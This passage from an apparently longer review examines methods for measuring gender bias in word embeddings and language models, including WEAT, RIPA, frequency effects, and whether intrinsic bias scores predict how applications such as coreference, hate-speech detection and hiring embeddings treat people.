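Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT generally doesn't give an unbiased word a score of zero. They call a word w unbiased if w · she = w · he, with the vectors at their original lengths. WEAT uses cosines, which divide each product by the lengths of both vectors, and a vector's length depends on how often its word occurs. In an invented example, both products are 1, and w, "she" and "he" have lengths 2, 2 and 2.5. The cosines are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1/5 = 0.20, so the unbiased word gets a female score of 0.05, about one standard deviation of ordinary gender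 projections.

The two scores generally balance only if the two gendered words are equally frequent. Ethayarajh and colleagues think most gendered words have a counterpart of roughly equal frequency. But *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times.

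Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but this part of their proof shows only that unequal frequencies shift the scores. A shift towards "male" makes words that lean male look more biased and words that lean female look less biased.

The frequency of the scored word also affects the result. Valentini and colleagues shuffled the words of Wikipedia five times and trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on each version. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its associations, including any with gender. Frequent words still came out male on average, and the male bias grew with frequency. With GloVe, rare words came out female.

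Valentini and colleagues describe the effect as large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. But they divide the average score by the spread of the scores, so a large effect means a consistent shift, not necessarily a big one. Vectors trained on real text show a similar pattern. In ready-made GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words lean male and rarer ones lean female. In the Google News vectors, the main shift affects only the 100 most frequent words, so it should matter less for occupations.

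A rare occupation could therefore look more female than a common one because it is rare. Frequency might also explain part of a result from Garg and colleagues. In every decade of their historical text, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to male words. They interpret this as an additional bias against women, but a shift in the measure's zero point could produce the same pattern.

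The overall distribution of the vectors can also distort the scores, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tried to correct for this by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions. Over 30% of 70 WEAT results then gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. Only two of the seven models were fixed embeddings like word2vec, and only three of the ten tests concerned gender, so the percentage could differ for gender tests on word2vec alone.

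### Door and curtain

The effect size in WEAT doesn't reflect how large a difference is when each target set contains a single word. The standard deviation of the two scores is then half the distance between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that, under WEAT, "door" is more male than "curtain" if the gendered words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if the gendered words are "man" and "woman". Comparing "dog" and "cat" using "womanly" and "manly" also gave an effect size of 2, although the underlying difference was 0.001.

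Nobody should run WEAT on single words, so we can learn little from this example about its normal use. Two target words can be divided between two sets in only two ways, which makes a significance test meaningless. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used at least eight words per set in their gender tests, and sixteen words can be divided evenly between two sets in 12,870 ways. They also took the words from earlier psychological studies, which kept them from choosing words to suit the result. Female names were closer to family words and male names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81.

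But dividing by the standard deviation causes problems with longer lists too. If every arts word leans more female than every mathematics word, the effect size can be close to 2 even when the difference is tiny. The effect size shows how cleanly the two sets separate, so a reader also needs the difference before division to judge how strong the association is.

### Does word2vec exaggerate the gender in its text?

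Because RIPA corresponds to a ratio of probabilities in the text, Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare the two. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and computed each word's score twice, from the counts and from the vectors. The table gives average sizes, ignoring direction:

| words | score from the text | score from the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words from appropriate gender analogies, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
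| 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words, drawn at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training left most words about as gendered as they were in the text but roughly doubled the scores of words with a clear link to gender. The female lean of "nurse" rose from 0.190 in the text to 1.047 in the vectors. "Doctor" also leaned slightly female, by 0.135 in the text and 0.059 in the vectors, although the famous analogy suggests it would lean male.

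The calculation requires two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate. A wrong overall scale would have affected all three groups, but the random words hardly changed. The researchers' explanation for the increase is that vectors also reflect indirect evidence from the neighbouring words that "nurse" and "she" share.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this amplification, but it isn't clear that the vectors exaggerate anything. The score from the text is based only on how often "nurse" occurs near the gendered words. Such counts can understate an association that writers take for granted, as the example of the male nurse showed. The vectors' higher score for "nurse" may partly correct for that.

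### What can better practice repair?

These measures avoid the worst faults of analogies. A program doesn't have to produce a new word, the rule against repeating an input word doesn't apply, and nobody can pick a striking answer from a long list. Similarity to a given word no longer affects the score.

The scores still depend on the base pair and the training settings, and they don't separate prejudice from subject matter. For example, "hormonal", one of the randomly drawn words, has a RIPA score of 0.551 towards female, about half that of "nurse". Direct bias and RIPA also don't measure gender information outside the chosen direction, so debiased vectors can get a perfect score and still form male and female clusters.

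Using several base pairs helps a great deal with instability. By a standard formula from psychological testing, the average of k scores that correlate at r with each other should correlate with the average of another k such scores at

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If r is 0.65, as estimated from Zhang and colleagues' results, scores from two sets of ten base pairs should correlate at about 0.95. Averaging cancels the peculiarities of pairs like "gal" and "guy", but it can't remove an error that most pairs share, such as one caused by male words being more frequent. An analyst could reduce that error by including pairs like "girl" and "boy", in which the female word is slightly more common in Wikipedia.

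WEAT treats words the way a psychological experiment treats people, so a low p-value in its significance test means only that the difference is consistent across the chosen words. It doesn't show whether word frequency has shifted the scores. It also doesn't show whether an association rests on thousands of sentences or a handful, which is why Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use a significance test with RIPA. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) still include WEAT in *FairLangProc*, a software package for measuring bias, but they make the significance test optional and turn it off in their example.

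Controls deal better with systematic errors. Testing random word sets, as Friedman and colleagues did, shows how high a score can get when the words have no common theme. Training new vectors on shuffled text shows how much of the score comes from word frequency alone, but this needs the original training text. Someone who has only the vectors can at least compare each occupation with other words of similar frequency.

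Valentini and colleagues prefer to measure bias from word counts instead of vectors. They take the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male words, which is essentially the ratio that RIPA estimates. In shuffled text, this measure skewed slightly male throughout but showed no clear dependence on frequency. Its significance can also be tested with ordinary methods based on the counts. But it uses only words that occur near each other, so phrases like "male nurse" would again distort the results.

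## Do bias scores from vectors predict how a system treats people?

Bolukbasi and colleagues give an example in which someone looks for a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University by searching for "cmu computer science phd student". The university's directory has 127 nearly identical pages, including John's and Mary's. A bias score would be useful if it could predict, before anyone builds the search engine, that John's page will rank above Mary's.

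### From a score to a ranking

Suppose the search engine represents each page by the average of its word vectors, and ranks pages by the dot product of that average with the query's vector q. Two pages of n words that differ only in the name then differ in score by

(John − Mary) · q / n

The numerator is the query's gender projection, with "John" and "Mary" as the base pair. In this simple engine, the right bias score would predict the order perfectly. On a 200-word page, a projection of 0.1 changes the page's score by only 0.0005, but that decides the order if the two pages are otherwise identical. If the students described different research, the words describing it would usually affect the order far more than the names.

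Most systems use the vectors less directly, feeding them into another program that learns its task from examples. That program may come to ignore the gender in the vectors or rely on it heavily, and the examples can contain their own biases. A WEAT score based on words like "algebra" and "poetry" may also have little to do with how the system treats the name "Mary". One therefore has to test whether bias scores predict outcomes.

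### The main test

When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), they knew of no earlier research confirming that bias scores from vectors predict how a system treats people, although work on debiasing relied on this. They trained embeddings with skip-gram word2vec and with fastText, which also uses vectors for fragments of each word. They then made each embedding more or less biased, measured its bias with WEAT, trained a system on it and measured how differently the system treated the two genders.

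They changed the bias in two ways. One was to remove some sentences from the training text, either stereotyped ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" or ones that go against a stereotype. The other was to adjust the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They avoided methods that subtract a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these leave the clusters of words intact. This choice favoured WEAT, since both methods they used do move words into different neighbourhoods.

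The first task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a system that relies on stereotypes may link "she" to the nurse. The researchers used a test set called WinoBias to compare performance on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that don't. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and here they compared performance on tweets aimed at women and other tweets. For both tasks they measured precision (how many of the system's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

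Across hundreds of trained systems, no correlation held in all conditions:

- In coreference with word2vec, higher WEAT scores went with larger gender gaps, a moderate correlation. With fastText there was no significant correlation.
- In English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. For recall, the correlation was moderately positive when they adjusted the vectors but moderately negative when they changed the text.
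- In Spanish hate speech, there was no positive correlation for gender, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText.

With unmodified fastText embeddings, precision was 10 points higher for English hate speech against men than against women, but with unmodified word2vec embeddings it was 4 points lower. Both sets of embeddings came from the same tweets, so the gender gap in the text alone can't explain the difference.

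Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that developers should test the application itself. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts, which is how social scientists use it.

### When the score uses the task's own words

The WEAT lists in that test compare career with family, and mathematics or science with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about physicians and secretaries. The weak correlations might only mean that the two measured different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and also ran WEAT on words taken from the tasks. For coreference, these were the stereotyped occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table shows the range of correlations between WEAT and the gender gap, for both kinds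 of embedding:

| words used in WEAT | coreference | hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference. With the standard lists, even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec did not reappear.

The correlations of up to 0.91 are less impressive than they look, because Katô and Miyao also used the WinoBias words, plus their close neighbours, to make the embeddings more or less biased. They pushed "she" towards or away from particular occupations, which changed both the WEAT scores and the coreference system's results. This is good evidence that these associations affect the system, but it doesn't show that WEAT could rank ordinary, unaltered embeddings, which probably differ much less from one another.

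Even at a WEAT score of 0, the coreference system still performed better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 in F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall). The system also learns from its own training text, which may account for some of this gap.

Matching the words barely helped with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so detecting hate speech takes more than associations between words. By contrast, WinoBias tests which occupation a system links to a pronoun, which is very close to what WEAT measures.

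*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence on the data in a language model. It re-examined a bias score that had correlated strongly with several outcomes when researchers computed both from the same dataset. When the score came from WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

### Vectors that depend on the sentence

A model like BERT, which Google published in 2018, starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. Each layer of the model then adjusts every vector using the others in the sentence, so "doctor" gets one vector in "she is a doctor" and another in "the doctor lost his keys".

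This makes analogy queries awkward. There is no longer a single vector for "man" to subtract from the one for "computer programmer", so an analyst would first have to choose sentences for all the words, including every possible answer. One can average over many sentences, but the choice of sentences then becomes another setting that affects the result. A language model also gives probabilities for words in a sentence, so researchers can simply measure whether it prefers "he" or "she" before "is a programmer". In the review of earlier work by Klein and colleagues, the homemaker analogy appears only under fixed vectors, and the methods for newer models are different:

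- **Association tests on sentences.** The Sentence Encoder Association Test puts the words of WEAT into simple sentences and compares the sentences' vectors.
- **Probabilities in templates.** One score measures how much more likely "he" becomes in "… is a programmer" than in the same sentence with the occupation also hidden, then does the same for "she". This corrects for a general preference for "he".
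- **Paired sentences.** The datasets CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet test whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a similar one that is less stereotyped or goes against the stereotype.
- **Tasks.** WinoBias and similar sets test what a system does with a pronoun.

*EuroGEST* (2025), a paper on gender stereotypes in many languages, adds stories, reference letters, and translations from languages without grammatical gender into languages with it.

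These tests avoid the forced answers of analogy queries, but their scores still don't reliably predict how a system behaves. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that different scores can give conflicting results, and that a bias score can change while a system's behaviour stays the same.

### Does "she" change the vector of "plumber"?

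If vectors adapt to the sentence, the word "she" should be able to override a stereotype. Klein and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a BERT model that they trained from scratch on Dutch books. They trained a classifier to separate male from female words, then used it to label a profession's vector as male or female in sentences like "the woman is a plumber". The label matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype, but in only 43.7% of those that didn't.

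Dutch has feminine forms for some professions, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, and these forms strongly affect the result. The effect of the subject is clearer with unmarked forms, which speakers use for both sexes. Converting the published accuracies into the share of vectors on the female side gives:

| unmarked profession nouns | subject is male | subject is female |
|---|---|---|
| professions with mostly women | 60% | 60% |
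| professions with mostly men | 7% | 9% |

The model computes a new vector for each sentence, but the gender in the profession's vector hardly changes with the subject.

This model is small, trained on about 26 million words, and larger models may well do better. Klein and colleagues also did not test any application. A male-leaning vector for "plumber" doesn't by itself predict a mistake, because the model could keep the subject's gender in the vector for "woman" and still translate the sentence correctly.

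### John and Mary in a language model

The closest recent test of the search example is *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, by An, Baumler and colleagues (2025). They computed a gender direction in four open language models from nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten base pairs, leaving out "Mary" and "John". They averaged each gendered word's vectors over 6,000 contexts from Wikipedia. A first name's projection onto this direction alone predicted the name's usual gender 68% to 81% of the time.

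They then gave the models biographies from 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted 470 different first names. The task was to predict the person's occupation. Only the name changed, so it had to be the cause of any difference in the answers. One biography described a writer of religious books for sports fans. Llama-3.1-8B output "pastor" when the writer was called Luis or Logan, but "journalist" for Alejandra or Margarete. Across all biographies of pastors, the more female a name was, the less often the model predicted the occupation correctly (a correlation of −0.55). More female names made correct predictions more frequent for dietitians (a correlation of 0.68).

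To see whether the vectors could reveal this bias, An and colleagues calculated for each occupation how closely the names' gender projections tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Across the 28 occupations, this internal score correlated with the bias in the answers at 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. But the score failed to detect biased answers for "nurse" and "journalist", and indicated bias for "physician" and "accountant" where the answers showed none.

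These correlations probably overstate what the vectors can predict, because the internal score includes the model's own probabilities for the occupations. Computing that score therefore requires running the task. The 2016 scenario calls for a score from the vectors alone, which would contain less information.

A model's probabilities can predict its answers much better if the test stays the same. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (*Bias after Prompting*, 2025) used WinoBias sentences for both measurements. They first compared the probabilities of the two possible occupations, then asked the model a multiple-choice question. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male. The results before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models.

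This result contradicts earlier suggestions that the bias in a trained model hardly matters for its later use. But the prediction is easy, since the model, the sentences and the measure are all the same, and it concerns the pattern of bias across occupations more than the amount. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers switched to a direct question.

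Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, found a strong link between a new probability score and what models generate, and they know of no earlier score for generative models with such a link. But the test of generated answers covered pleasant words and film reviews, so it doesn't show whether the link holds for gender bias.

### An audit of models for hiring

Text-embedding models resemble the imagined search engine more than chat models do. They turn a whole résumé or job advertisement into one vector, and a recommender can rank candidates by how close their vectors are to the job's. Yadav (2026) audited six such models in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, using 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. Yadav measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession and counted a lower cosine as more bias.

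The original model, E5-Base, scored 0.776. A version trained further to tell relevant from irrelevant documents scored 0.764, which was not a significant change. A version trained to imitate another model's output, a method called distillation, scored 0.599, with lower scores in all 28 professions.

Yadav also describes an error in an earlier analysis, which treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent although they came from only thousands of people. This made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look highly statistically significant. The corrected analysis compares professions instead.

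The measure is weaker than the statistics because it doesn't compare the similarity between men's and women's biographies with the similarity between two men's or two women's. If further training spreads all biographies out, the cosine between men's and women's biographies falls even if gender plays no part. Yadav found that the effect of distillation was unstable and sometimes reversed after centring the vectors on their average or removing their main directions, which is a sign of this problem.

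The audit therefore relies partly on a second test with StereoSet, which compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. In the gender category, only the smaller distilled model showed a significant preference for stereotypes, with a cosine difference of 0.013. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 24 comparisons at the 0.05 level, though the distilled models also favoured stereotypes about professions. Yadav did not measure rankings, so we don't know whether a recommender based on these models would rank women lower.

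*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is similarly cautious about WEAT. It applied the test to job advertisements in two current text-embedding models and found that advertisements with "communal" language lay closer to female words than those with "agentic" language. The study measured behaviour in different models and calls the WEAT results indirect evidence.

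### When the test itself changes the answer

Measuring behaviour directly is better than inferring it from vectors, but the wording of the test can change the result. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open language models about people with attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction, as test prompts usually do.

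To compare two prompts, they added up the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring signs, and halved the total:

shift = ½ (|change in he| + |change in she| + |change in they|)

A shift of 0 means the prompts gave the same result, and a shift of 1 means all the probability moved to other pronouns. The average was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, but not in Llama-3.1-8B.

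When the prompt made the test more obvious, the models consistently used "he" less and "they" more, while the change in "she" varied between models. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" rather than a "word" may change the question, but that wording should favour "he" or "she" over "they", and the models shifted towards "they".

When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed. The models may have learned that text which discusses gender uses pronouns differently from other text. Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

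A system that scores low on a test that is obviously about bias may therefore still be biased in ordinary use. The name-swapping experiment by An and colleagues has less of this problem, because its prompts never mention gender. The same approach would work for the search engine. A tester could swap "John" and "Mary" on otherwise identical pages and see which page the search engine ranks first.
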